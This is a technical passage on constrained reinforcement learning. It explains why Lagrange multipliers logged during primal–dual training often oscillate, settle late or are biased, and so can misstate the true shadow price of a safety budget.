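Suppose the warehouse logs each contact twice, as a collision and as a safety event, with a budget of 20 for each log. Any two non-negative multipliers that add up to 2 are then optimal. Tightening one budget alone loses 2 units of reward per unit, because leaving the other unchanged does not reduce the loss. Loosening one alone gains nothing, because the other still binds. If a run ends with multipliers of 1 and 1, neither gives the effect of changing its own budget alone. Only their sum has a clear meaning,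 which is the change in reward per unit when both budgets move together.

The linear independence constraint qualification is the standard condition that rules this out. It requires that no binding constraint's gradient be a linear combination of the others'. *Sensitivity analysis for parametric nonlinear programming* (2025) explains that without this condition the dual solution becomes non-unique. Costs are rarely exact duplicates, but they are often strongly related. In *CLAUSE*, for example, more interaction steps presumably mean more tokens, so the multipliers on steps and tokens might be hard to determine separately even if their combined effect is well determined.

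A problem with infinitely many constraints, such as a separate limit at every point of a continuous region, can have a unique dual solution that does not assign a meaningful price to any individual constraint. *Strong duality and sensitivity analysis in semi-infinite linear programming* (2015) gives an example in which the only dual solution is a kind of limit with this problem.

### A correct price and no policy to go with it

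*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem in which duality holds but no fixed weighting of the rewards is enough for the agent to learn the solution. An agent moves among three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time at R₁ and a third at R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible at R₀. The solution is to choose between the two available moves by tossing a fair coin at every step, which gives each place a third of the time.

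Weights λ₁ and λ₂ on time spent at R₁ and R₂ can replace the two requirements, with time at R₀ worth 1. If both weights are below 1, the agent does best to return to R₀ at every opportunity, which puts it there half the time. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the agent stays at R₁ for ever, and likewise for R₂. Each of these policies breaks at least one requirement, unless options tie and the agent happens to choose a policy that meets both. That leaves λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, which makes time at every place worth the same, so every policy is optimal, not only the correct one.

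The multipliers are still valid shadow prices. Near the given requirements, the largest share of time the agent can spend at R₀ is one minus the two required shares. Raising either requirement by 0.01 reduces that share by 0.01, so each shadow price is exactly 1. The example is an objection to using λ* to recover a policy, but λ* can still be read as the marginal loss of reward.

The warehouse robot has the same difficulty with a single constraint. At d = 20 and λ* = 2, the slow route scores 60 − 20 = 40 and the fast route scores 100 − 60 = 40, so every mixture of them also scores 40. Only the even mixture uses the budget exactly and earns a reward of 80. On a straight stretch of the frontier, the optimal multiplier is unique but doesn't determine the policy. At the corner at d = 10, the policy is determined, but more than one multiplier is optimal.

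Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be widespread. An unconstrained MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one often needs randomness, and when it does, several policies must tie at λ*. Their remedy is to give the policy the current multiplier as an extra input and keep updating the multiplier after deployment. When they ran ordinary primal–dual training on the three-place problem for 400,000 rollouts, the multiplier rose and fell and the policy kept switching with it. The individual policies did not solve the task, but the agent's time averaged over the whole run met both requirements.

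## Why the multiplier oscillates and what its average records

In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' three-place problem, the multiplier λ kept cycling because it responds to accumulated violation. λ rises while the cost is over budget, so it peaks when the cost returns to the budget. The penalty is then too large, and the agent keeps cutting its cost. λ falls only while the cost is under budget, and by the time the penalty is small enough, the cost is too low. Whether these swings die out depends largely on the shape of the frontier.

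### The running example with a gradual agent

Take the agent with reward 20x − x², cost x and a budget of 4. Suppose that it no longer jumps to the best x for each λ but moves gradually in the direction that improves 20x − x² − λx:

ẋ = a(20 − 2x − λ)

λ̇ = b(x − 4)

The dots denote rates of change over training time, and a and b set the speeds of the policy and the multiplier. Both rates are zero only at x = 4 and λ = 12, the correct solution. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

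ẍ + 2aẋ + ab(x − 4) = 0

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the cost towards the budget, and the middle term acts as friction. Trying solutions of the form e^(st) gives s² + 2as + ab = 0, so s = −a ± √(a² − ab). If b is at most a, the roots are real and the system settles without oscillating. If b exceeds a, the roots are complex and the system oscillates, with swings that shrink in proportion to e^(−at). With b = 16a, starting at x = 4 and λ = 0, the multiplier climbs to 17.3, drops to 9.6, rises to 13.1 and gradually settles at 12.

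The friction comes entirely from the −x² in the reward. Replace the reward by 12x, so that every unit of budget is worth exactly 12. The first equation becomes ẋ = a(12 − λ), and the friction term vanishes. With b = 16a and the same start, the solution is

x = 4 + 3 sin(4at)

λ = 12 − 12 cos(4at)

The multiplier λ now swings between 0 and 24 indefinitely, around a true price of 12, while the cost swings between 1 and 7. The cost equals the budget only when λ is 0 or 24, and is furthest from it, at 1 or 7, when λ is 12. An engineer who stops training when the cost equals the budget would therefore record a price of either 0 or 24.

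### Why a CMDP has so little friction

*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) proposes a training method intended to stop these oscillations. It points out that the Lagrangian of a CMDP is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the occupancy measure for a fixed λ and linear in λ for a fixed occupancy measure. Like the 12x example, the Lagrangian therefore has no term corresponding to −x².

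The warehouse robot with a budget of 20 is an example of this. If it takes the fast route with probability p and the slow route otherwise, its Lagrangian changes by 40 − 20λ per unit of p, regardless of p. So on a straight stretch of the frontier, the multiplier has only one correct value but doesn't tend to settle there. At the corner at d = 10, training can stop with the multiplier anywhere from 2 to 6.

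Neural networks complicate this, because their parameters are not occupancy measures. Platt and Barr (1988) analysed the general case, and Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, restate their result. For minimising f(x) subject to g(x) = 0, with a multiplier speed of α, the parameters follow

ẍ + Aẋ + α g(x)∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

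The damping matrix A is built from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. If A is positive definite, there is friction in every direction and the system converges to a point that satisfies the constraint, though it may oscillate on the way. In the running example, f = x² − 20x gives A = 2, while f = −12x gives A = 0, so there is no friction. A neural network might add curvature, but nothing guarantees that it is positive in every direction, and the friction also changes with λ.

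Stooke and colleagues trained simulated robots in Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium. On DoggoButton1, a task for a four-legged robot with 12 joints, they set a cost limit of 200. The cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, 90 degrees out of phase, like the sine and cosine above. They found either oscillation or an overshoot that was slow to settle in most Safety Gym environments.

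The phase shift is weaker evidence than it looks, because the multiplier adds up past violations and so would lag a quarter of a cycle behind any regular swing in cost, whatever its cause. Better evidence comes from another task, DoggoGoal2, where Stooke and colleagues varied the multiplier's learning rate. As the learning rate rose, the cost swings became shorter and smaller, which the spring equation predicts and an outside disturbance would not obviously explain.

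Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, also attribute the oscillation to the lag between the multiplier and the policy. They study systems in which a neural network outputs a separate multiplier for each state. This makes the problem worse because raising the penalty at a hazard also raises it in nearby safe states, and the network can lose a penalty that is still needed when the policy moves elsewhere. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that oscillation near the constraint boundary remains common.

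### Discrete steps spiral outward

Real training takes steps of finite size. In the 12x example, let the policy's step size be α and the multiplier's η_λ, and update both at once from their old values. The quantity

η_λ(x − 4)² + α(λ − 12)²

measures the distance from the solution, and multiplying out the two updates shows that each step increases it by a factor of exactly 1 + αη_λ. With α = 0.05 and η_λ = 0.8, that is 4% per update. A cycle takes about 32 updates, so the swings would nearly double in each one. They cannot grow indefinitely, because neither x nor λ can go below zero. Starting from x = 4 and λ = 0, the run soon repeats a cycle in which λ moves between 0 and about 28.

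Moskovitz and colleagues illustrate the same spiral on the simplest bilinear function, xy, where simultaneous gradient steps diverge for any positive learning rate. Smaller steps only slow the spiral down. If the updates alternate, so that λ responds to the cost of the newly updated policy, the swings in the 12x example neither grow nor shrink, as long as the steps are small.

In one experiment by Moskovitz and colleagues, a simulated two-legged robot had to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The learning curves looked stable when averaged over random seeds, but individual runs alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. They also found that the constraint thresholds in an established benchmark, the Real-World RL Suite, had extreme values because its users wanted to avoid oscillation. At such thresholds either the reward or the constraint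 dominates, so a steady multiplier there is poor evidence that it would be steady at an intermediate threshold, where neither dominates.

### What an average recovers

In the frictionless example, the multiplier averages exactly 12 over a full cycle because x ends where it started, so its rate of change, a(12 − λ), must average zero. The same argument works for the running example if some disturbance keeps it cycling. Both λ and x return to their starting values, so x averages 4 and 20 − 2x − λ averages zero, which again makes the average multiplier 12.

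On other frontiers, the average multiplier can differ from the shadow price. An agent that moves gradually along its frontier follows ẋ = a(v′(x) − λ), where v′(x) is the slope at cost x. Over a full cycle, the average multiplier equals the average slope at the costs the agent visited, which need not equal the slope at the budget. For example, if v(d) = 100 ln(1 + d), the shadow price at a budget of 4 is 20, but the multiplier averages 25 when noise keeps the cost swinging sinusoidally between 1 and 7. The slope is 50 at a cost of 1 and 12.5 at a cost of 7, so the low-cost half of the cycle raises the average more than the high-cost half lowers it.

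Limits on the policy can also bias the average. In the discrete cycle above, the floor at x = 0 raises the average multiplier to about 12.5.

Theorems about averages, often called ergodic guarantees, generalise this. Nedić and Ozdaglar (2009), in *Subgradient Methods for Saddle-Point Problems*, study functions that are convex in the minimised variable and concave in the maximised one. They build approximate solutions by averaging the iterates, the algorithm's successive values, and bound the error after any number of updates. For CMDPs, Moskovitz and colleagues cite a related result from game theory. It requires both updates to be no-regret algorithms, meaning that their average excess loss over the best fixed choice in hindsight tends to zero. The averaged occupancy measure and multiplier then converge to a solution.

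With a constant step size, the usual bounds leave an error that remains however long training lasts. For example, suppose the warehouse robot responds perfectly to each λ, the budget is 20, η_λ = 0.06, and λ starts at zero. The fast route is 10 over budget, so λ rises by 0.6 per update until it reaches 2.4. The robot then takes the slow route, λ drops to 1.8, and λ keeps alternating between these two values. Their average is 2.1, while the true price is 2.

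These guarantees also concern the value of the Lagrangian, so they constrain the multiplier only indirectly. In the running example, the maximised Lagrangian equals 64 + (λ − 12)²/4, so any averaged multiplier between 10 and 14 brings it within 1 of the optimum, an error of 1.6%. For the robot at d = 20, the maximised Lagrangian rises by 10 for each unit of error in λ, so the multiplier must be between 1.9 and 2.1 to bring it within 1 of the optimum. *Alternating Subgradient Methods for Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* (2023) likewise proves that averaged function values converge under alternating updates. It assumes bounded subgradients and shrinking step sizes whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum.

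A CMDP meets the convexity assumption when it is optimized over occupancy measures, but generally not when it is optimized over a network's weights. Moskovitz and colleagues tested this on a two-state problem where the agent could collect reward at most half the time. Averaging worked when the policy was a table of probabilities but failed when they averaged a network's parameters. The multiplier can still be averaged because it is a single number, but with a network the theorem no longer guarantees that the average is close to λ*.

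### Averaging over part of a cycle

Anyone reading a log has to choose a window to average over, and that window will rarely contain a whole number of cycles. In the frictionless example, an average over n cycles can differ from 12 by up to 12·|sin(πn)|/(πn), depending on where the window starts.

| Window, in cycles | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 22.8 |
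| 0.5 | 4.4 | 19.6 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 1.5 | 9.5 | 14.5 |
| 2.5 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| 10.5 | 11.6 | 12.4 |

Averaging λ over one full cycle is better than averaging it over ten and a half cycles. An average over the last tenth of training can be misleading if the period is long, because that tenth may cover only the top of one swing. It is safer to average from one peak of λ to a later peak, so that the window covers whole cycles.

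The recorded values of λ can be used to check the average cost. Unless λ has hit zero or a cap, its total change over a window equals η_λ times the sum of the violations. So if λ starts and ends the window at the same value, the average measured cost equals the budget. The average reward over the window then corresponds to the intended budget, though the average multiplier may still be wrong.

For one comparison, Moskovitz and colleagues averaged over seeds instead, estimating the optimal multiplier as the mean of its final values across the seeds of a standard method. Their experiments used eight seeds. If eight runs of the frictionless example stopped at random points in the cycle, each final value would have a standard deviation of about 8.5 and their average would have one of 3, so an error of 3 on a price of 12 would be common. If the runs shared a starting value and learning rates,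 their multipliers might also peak at about the same time, and averaging would then remove little of the error.

### The final policy may not match the average multiplier

The warehouse robot's multiplier averages 2.1, close to the true price, but its policy never becomes optimal. The policy alternates between the slow route and the fast one, earning 80 on average at a cost of 20, which is the best the budget allows. If training stops on the fast route, the saved policy has a cost of 30, which is 50% above the budget. An average multiplier should therefore appear beside the average reward and cost over the same window, because the final policy's results come from a different point on the frontier.

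Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a version of this for long-run averages. Their agent keeps updating the multiplier as it acts, always using the best policy for the current value. If a strictly compliant policy exists and measurements are unbiased, the agent's behaviour over time meets the constraints with probability one. Its average reward is within η_λB²/2 of the optimum, where B bounds how far each step's constraint reward can be from the required level. The theorem doesn't identify an update after which one could stop and keep a nearly optimal policy.

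One could instead deploy a mixture by saving every policy from the run and drawing one at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and satisfies the constraint only on average, so the policy drawn could violate it badly.

Training a new policy with the multiplier fixed at its average doesn't reliably work either, since several policies can be optimal at that value. Moskovitz and colleagues compared agents trained this way with their own method on simulated robots, and their method scored higher in every case. The score was the task reward minus a penalty for exceeding the constraint, weighted by an estimate of the optimal multiplier. That estimate was the average of the oscillating baselines' multipliers, so any error in the average would have affected the scores.

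### Methods that make the last value converge

Several methods have last-iterate convergence, in which the final policy or multiplier approaches a solution without averaging. The value λ converges to depends on how the method removes the oscillation.

ReLOAD uses optimistic gradients. Each update replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which extrapolates the latest change in the gradient and turns the spiral inward. Both the policy and the multiplier need this correction. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that correcting only one is not enough on some problems, and in their demonstration on xy the iterates then kept cycling. With both corrections, the occupancy measure and the multiplier converge together to a solution. The added term vanishes once the gradients stop changing, so it doesn't shift the price.

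The proof treats the occupancy measure as the variable, and according to the paper, theory for the non-convex version is lacking. In the two-state experiment with a network, standard training oscillated around the solution, while ReLOAD reached it with some remaining noise.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, prove a more explicit result for an optimistic method that updates the policy directly. The distance between λ and the set of optimal multipliers shrinks geometrically. This is about as strong a guarantee as a log reader could hope for, but it has demanding conditions:

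- some policy satisfies the constraint strictly;
- every state has a positive probability of being the starting state;
- all optimal policies visit the states equally often;
- the step size is small enough, and the algorithm knows the exact values of its policies.

The rate of convergence also depends on constants of the problem, so convergence may be very slow. At a corner of the frontier, the set of optimal multipliers is an interval, and λ may converge to any price in it.

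*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) applies optimistic updates to language model training. Its objective is reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, so the shadow price is the marginal loss in that combined objective, which can differ from the marginal loss in reward alone.

A quadratic penalty on the violation can also supply the missing friction. In the 12x example, subtracting (c/2)(x − 4)² from the agent's objective adds a friction term acẋ. The penalty has zero slope at x = 4, so the solution still has λ = 12. This is the augmented Lagrangian method. Zhang and colleagues adapt it to networks of multipliers and prove that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses it for a single policy. According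 to Lu and colleagues, that method must solve an inner problem accurately before each multiplier update, and its guarantee requires every state to be a possible starting state.

### The bias that regularisation adds

Other methods make λ converge by changing the problem. RPG-PD, the other method in the 2023 paper by Ding and colleagues, adds an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for acting randomly, and a quadratic term in λ, which pulls the multiplier towards zero. The altered problem has a unique solution, and the policy and multiplier approach a neighbourhood of it whose size depends on the step size and regularisation strength. The convergence guarantee therefore applies to the altered problem's multiplier, which can differ from λ*.

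The pull on λ works like a leak. With strength μ, the multiplier equation becomes

λ̇ = b(x − 4 − μλ)

so λ stops changing when the cost is above the budget by μλ. In the running example this happens at λ = 12/(1 + 2μ). With μ = 0.08, the multiplier settles at 10.34 and the cost at 4.83. The multiplier is too low for the budget of 4, but it equals the slope of the frontier at 4.83. In the 12x example, the cost settles at 4.96 and the multiplier at exactly 12, because the slope is the same everywhere. So if the leak is the only regularisation and the run has settled, the multiplier is best read as the price at the cost the agent actually reached.

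The entropy bonus moves the multiplier away from the true price even on a straight frontier. Suppose the warehouse robot chooses only between the slow and fast routes, with a budget of 15. It takes the fast route a quarter of the time, and the true price is 2. A larger budget would let it choose more evenly, which would increase entropy as well as reward, so with an entropy weight of 10 the multiplier rises to 2.55. At a budget of 25, the robot takes the fast route three quarters of the time, and a larger budget would make its choice less even, so the multiplier falls to 1.45.

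Ding and colleagues compared their methods with a standard primal–dual method in a small experiment. The standard method oscillated, and its last policy violated the constraint. RPG-PD oscillated at first and then settled. Its reward was slightly lower than the optimistic method's because of the regularisation.

Weaker regularisation reduces both the bias and the friction. In the 12x example, the leak adds a friction coefficient of bμ, so halving μ makes the swings take twice as long to die out. The theoretical guarantees reflect the same trade-off. The bound for RPG-PD guarantees that the reward and the constraint are within ε of their targets after on the order of 1/ε⁶ updates, or 10¹² for ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

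Lu and colleagues also regularise both the policy and λ, and reduce the order to 1/ε^3.5, or 10⁷ by the same calculation, provided training starts from a good policy for the initial λ. They prove that the last multiplier approaches the regularised optimum, up to an error from imperfect policy updates. Their method then trains a final policy at that multiplier. This works because the entropy bonus leaves only one best policy for each λ, which rules out the ties that made the three-place agent fail. A version without the leak averages the multipliers first and trains the final policy at the average.

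## How learning rate, starting value and stopping time shape the multiplier

Even a run that never oscillates can log the wrong price, because training may stop before λ has finished moving. If λ never reaches zero or an upper limit, the basic updates of a whole run add up to

λ_T − λ_0 = η_λ × (sum of all violations up to update T)

where updates with cost under the budget count as negative violations. The logged value is therefore a record of how far the agent has overspent during the run. Two agents on completely different frontiers log the same number if they start at the same λ, use the same rate and overspend by the same total. The record becomes a price only once the loop has settled, because the agent then keeps overspending until the penalty is large enough to stop it.

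If a run settles at λ*, the agent's total overspending must be (λ* − λ_0)/η_λ. In the running example, with reward 20x − x², a budget of 4 and λ* = 12, an agent whose multiplier starts at zero overspends by 24 units if η_λ = 0.5, and by 12,000 if η_λ = 0.001. A low dual learning rate therefore makes training less safe. Starting above λ* has the opposite effect, since the agent must then underspend for λ to come down.

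The identity can also reveal inconsistencies in a log. In the factory problem from the economics survey, λ stayed at 1.40 although average emissions were 2.91 tons under the budget. With a fixed learning rate, the basic update would have kept lowering λ. Either the rate had shrunk by then, or the emissions used in the updates were higher than those in the final results.

### How long the multiplier takes to settle

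Suppose the agent in the running example adjusts gradually, at speed a, and the multiplier moves at a much lower speed b. The slower of the two roots, −a + √(a² − ab), is then close to −b/2, so a run that starts at zero follows

λ(t) ≈ 12 − 12e^(−bt/2)

The error in λ decays with a time constant of about 2/b. After one time constant λ is still only 7.6, and it takes a total time of about 9.2/b to come within 1% of the shadow price.

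The 2 in 2/b is the curvature of the frontier, the rate at which its slope changes. Where the slope changes quickly, a wrong λ moves the agent's cost only slightly away from the budget, so the violation is small and λ moves slowly toward the correct value. Multiplying the rewards by a constant greater than one raises both the shadow price and the curvature. When Stooke and colleagues multiplied the rewards by ten on a simple navigation task, λ had not reached its full value by the end of training.

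A lower learning rate moves the multiplier more slowly, but it also averages out more of the noise in the measured cost. The table shows the running example after 1,750 updates, for an agent that responds perfectly to every λ and a cost measurement with a standard deviation of 2. The true price is 12 throughout.

| η_λ | Average λ, starting at 0 | Average λ, starting at 20 | Standard deviation of λ |
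|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 19.3 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 7.0 | 15.3 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 2.3 |

At the lowest learning rate, the logged λ stays close to its starting value. Random seeds also agree most closely at that rate, so the agent's cost is a better guide than agreement between seeds to whether λ has converged. At a rate of 0.001, the agent ends with a cost of 6.5 or 2.3, depending on where λ started, so it has clearly not settled at the budget of 4 in either case.

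Starting λ at λ* doesn't solve the problem either. Stooke and colleagues point out that λ can still move away, because each update only partly optimises the policy. Suppose the agent in the running example has already learned to maximise reward alone, so that x = 10, and training then starts with λ = 12. The multiplier rises while the agent learns to reduce its cost, and with b = a it reaches 14.2 before returning to 12.

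### What two-timescale theory requires

Convergence proofs deal with this lag by making the multiplier slower and slower relative to the policy. Vivek Borkar used the idea in a 2005 algorithm for CMDPs. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply it to deep reinforcement learning. Their method, RCPO, trains a critic, which estimates future penalised reward, alongside the policy and λ. The critic must learn fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest of all. If η_λ(k) and η_θ(k) are the step sizes for λ and the policy at update k, the theorem requires that

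- both sequences have an infinite sum;
- their squares have a finite sum;
- the ratio η_λ(k)/η_θ(k) tends to zero.

An infinite sum of step sizes lets λ travel any distance, however bad its starting value, and a finite sum of their squares makes the noise average out. Because λ's step size shrinks relative to the policy's, the policy has in effect finished adapting to the current λ before λ changes noticeably, so each constraint violation reflects a fully trained policy. Steps of 1/k for λ and 1/k^0.6 for the policy satisfy all three conditions.

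*A policy gradient approach for Finite Horizon Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) imposes the same ordering on an algorithm that updates once per episode. *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) gives the running estimate of average cost its own step size, alongside those for the critic, the policy and λ.

Fixed learning rates break two of the conditions. Their squares add up to infinity, so the noise in λ never dies out, as the last column of the table shows. Their ratio also stays constant, so the policy always lags behind λ by about the same amount.

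A more basic difficulty is that the conditions concern only infinite sums and limits, so they don't restrict the step sizes in any finite training run. In the running example, step sizes of 0.1/k for λ satisfy the conditions, and λ converges to 12, but slowly. Starting from zero, it reaches 4.0 after 1,750 updates and only 6.2 after a million.

The theorem also guarantees convergence only to a local solution, which is not enough to show that the multiplier is a shadow price. That solution complies with the budget if every local minimum of the cost does. Tessler and colleagues note that convergence to the best compliant policy would need stricter assumptions, such as convexity, which do not hold in practice.

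Their own experiments with simulated robots used nearly fixed learning rates. The rate for λ started at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and was multiplied by 1 − 10⁻⁹ at each step, so it fell by at most 0.1% over a run of a million samples. If training had continued forever, the step sizes would have added up to a finite total of 500, which breaks the first condition. The policy's learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴ and the critic's was half that, although in theory the critic should learn faster. Nominal rates are only a rough guide to how fast a neural network learns, so this may not have mattered much.

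At such a low rate, λ could rise over the whole run by at most 0.5 per unit of average violation. On the Ant task, the limit on motor torque was 25%. The RCPO policy ended at 15.2%, compared with 36.7% for a policy trained without a penalty. Torque was so far below the limit that the updates must still have been lowering λ when training stopped, unless λ was already zero. In a separate grid-world experiment, Tessler and colleagues started λ at 0.6 to save time and used a learning rate of 0.000025. If the agent's failure probability had stayed 0.1 above the limit, λ would have taken 40,000 updates to rise by 0.1.

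### When an optimiser updates the multiplier

The identity assumes plain gradient steps, but many programs update λ with a general-purpose optimiser. In OmniSafe, the class that holds λ accepts any optimiser from the machine learning library PyTorch. It sets no default optimiser or learning rate, so anyone interpreting the log also needs the run's configuration. The code comments describe the basic update, which is correct for plain gradient descent but wrong for Adam, one of the most common optimisers.

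Adam divides a running average of the gradient, which here is the violation, by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If the violation stays constant, the result is 1 or −1, and λ moves by η_λ per update whatever the violation's size. For example, with a learning rate of 0.035 and plain gradient steps, a constant violation of 100 raises λ from zero to above 12 in four updates, while a violation of 1 takes 343. With Adam, both take 343.

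The learning rate and the number of updates limit how high λ can climb in a run. With a steady violation, λ can move at most about 1,750 × 0.035 ≈ 61 in 1,750 updates at a learning rate of 0.035. If the true shadow price is 100, the logged value will be about 61, however dangerously the agent behaves. The limit is not strict, because Adam takes larger steps when violations are growing. At Adam's usual settings, a sudden violation after a long period with the cost almost exactly on budget can produce steps more than six times the learning rate.

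Adam also changes the effective rate during the run. When violations are typically around 20, a rate of 0.035 acts like a plain rate of 0.035/20 = 0.00175. Once they shrink to around 0.5, it acts like 0.07. So λ moves less per unit of violation when the agent is far over budget than when it is close. At the usual settings, Adam's running average of squared violations covers roughly the last 1,000 updates, so large early violations can keep the effective rate low for most of a short run.

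A similar distortion occurs when a neural network outputs λ. The 2026 paper on multiplier networks by Zhang and colleagues shows that gradient ascent on the network's weights differs from true dual ascent because the network's nonlinearity changes the effective step size. In the simplest case, a single parameter ξ sets λ through the softplus function, λ = ln(1 + e^ξ), which keeps λ positive. A small gradient step on ξ then changes λ by η_λ(1 − e^(−λ))² times the violation. This is 90% of the nominal step at λ = 3 but only about 0.01% at λ = 0.01, so a multiplier that starts near zero may stay there for a long time even if the true shadow price is high.

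### Experiments that vary the rate

When Stooke and colleagues raised the dual learning rate, which they call K_I, on DoggoGoal2, the swings in cost eventually disappeared, but at the highest rates the return fell.

To find out why, they looked at the multiplier on a different task, DoggoButton1. With a learning rate of 0.001, the cost oscillated. With a rate of 0.1, the cost responded quickly and stayed under control, but the long-run return was lower. They plotted λ/(1 + λ), the relative weight of cost in the objective, over the first 500 updates. At the higher rate, this weight kept jumping between its extremes. They attribute the lower return to these swings, since the agent had little chance to learn the task while the penalty was near its maximum.

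So a cost curve can follow the budget closely even when λ is far from the price. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the extreme case, in which the policy is held fixed and the algorithm solves exactly for the best λ between zero and a cap. The answer is zero whenever the cost is under budget and the cap whenever it is over. A very fast multiplier switches between the two in nearly the same way. Its individual values are then almost useless for estimating the price, though the share of time it spends at the cap might be informative.

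*LOCU* (2026) repeated the sweep of K_I on a task with several constraints, using a PID update. Only a narrow range of values, including 0.001, kept the costs fairly steady at their limits. Each curve averaged the runs with a given K_I over the other two PID settings, so a value could look bad because of the settings paired with it. Still, the result suggests that a rate that works for one constraint may not work for several.

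Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, varied the multiplier's learning rate for two methods. One used a single λ on a robot task with a speed limit, and the other used a network of multipliers on a driving task. Raising the rate could make performance much worse, especially with the network. They recommend a rate much lower than the policy's, and used 10⁻⁵ for λ and 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the policy in their main experiments.

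Their results on the speed-limit task also show the opposite risk. The method with a single λ ended with the robot speeding in 27% of steps. Each such step costs 1, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the total cost is about 27, while the limit was 0.1. The update was therefore still raising λ at the end, and λ was too low to enforce the limit. With plain steps at this learning rate, λ rises by 1 for every 100,000 units of accumulated violation, which takes about 3,700 updates at a violation of 27.

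### A false price for a slack constraint

If the best policy stays under the budget without any penalty, the shadow price is zero. The training multiplier λ can still be well above zero, because it cannot go negative. When λ is at zero, a batch of episodes with unusually high cost raises it, but an unusually safe batch cannot lower it, so the noise does not cancel out.

This effect is easy to bound for a fixed policy. Let s be the slack (the budget minus the average cost) and σ the standard deviation of the measured cost, with independent noise at each update.

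1. The new λ is max(0, λ + η_λ × violation), so its square is at most (λ + η_λ × violation)².
2. The violation averages −s and its square averages σ² + s². Each update therefore changes the average of λ² by at most −2η_λ s × (average λ) + η_λ²(σ² + s²).
3. In the long run the average of λ² stops changing, so this expression cannot be negative.

Hence

average λ ≤ η_λ(σ² + s²)/(2s) ≈ η_λσ²/(2s)

where the approximation holds if the noise is much larger than the slack. With η_λ = 0.035, σ = 20 and s = 2, the result is 3.5. For normally distributed noise the actual average is about 3.1, so the bound is fairly tight. An engineer would conclude that each unit of budget is worth about 3 units of reward, when loosening the budget would gain nothing at all.

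The false price is proportional to the learning rate and to the variance of the measured cost, so averaging four times as many episodes per update cuts it to a quarter. Adam also reduces it here, to roughly 0.2, because it divides updates by the typical violation, which is 20, and so lowers the effective learning rate. If violations were typically well below 1, Adam would raise the false price.

In real training, the policy responds to the false price. A positive λ makes the agent safer, which increases the slack and lowers λ. With a budget of 12, the agent in the running example would choose x = 10 without any penalty, so the slack is again 2. Under the same noise and learning rate, λ averages somewhat less than 2. The agent gives up a little reward to satisfy a constraint it would have satisfied anyway.

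One result from Tessler and colleagues may be a severe case. On the Walker2d task, a policy trained without a penalty used 24.6% torque, just under the 25% limit, and earned a reward of 3,364. The RCPO policy used 25.2% and earned 592. If λ had stayed at zero, RCPO would have been the same as training without a penalty, so λ was presumably positive for part of the run. Perhaps torque exceeded the limit early on and raised λ, and the penalty then steered the policy into a poor local solution. Chance differences between runs could also explain some of the gap in reward.

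Readers can detect this kind of error if the log includes the average measured cost. If a constraint has a positive price, the average cost of a settled run equals the budget. A steady positive λ with an average cost clearly below the budget is therefore a sign of noise, or of a λ that is still coming down from a high starting value.

### Upper limits on the multiplier

Many implementations cap λ, usually to keep training stable. In OmniSafe the cap is optional and off by default. A cap above λ* mainly limits how far λ can overshoot, but a cap below λ* makes λ settle at the cap instead of the shadow price. With a cap of 8 in the running example, λ climbs to 8 and stays there while the agent's cost settles at 6, two units over budget. The logged multiplier is then steady and the same for every random seed, even though it is below λ*.

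*Structural Dual Adaptation* bounds the violation that can remain when the multiplier's cap is too low. If a known safe policy is under the budget by a margin ξ and its reward is at most Δ below the maximum, a run whose multiplier stays at the cap can exceed the budget by at most Δ/λ_max − ξ. The proof includes an entropy bonus in the reward, but the argument works without one. In the running example, the policy x = 0 has a margin of 4 and a reward 100 below the maximum, so a cap of 8 gives a bound of 8.5, while the actual violation is 2. The bound guarantees compliance only for caps of 25 or more, about twice the true price.

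If training cannot find a policy that satisfies the budget, λ keeps rising until it reaches the cap or training ends. Tessler and colleagues say that the constraint is then only a regularising term, with a maximum strength of λ_max. Without a cap, the final λ depends mostly on how long the run lasted.

In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) use a cap that also determines how fast λ moves. Their agent has fixed network weights and adapts to a new task from its earlier episodes. During deployment, the multiplier λ makes actions with high predicted cost less likely, and the system updates it after every episode. Even if λ settled, it could not strictly be a reward price, because it changes action probabilities directly instead of subtracting a cost from a reward.

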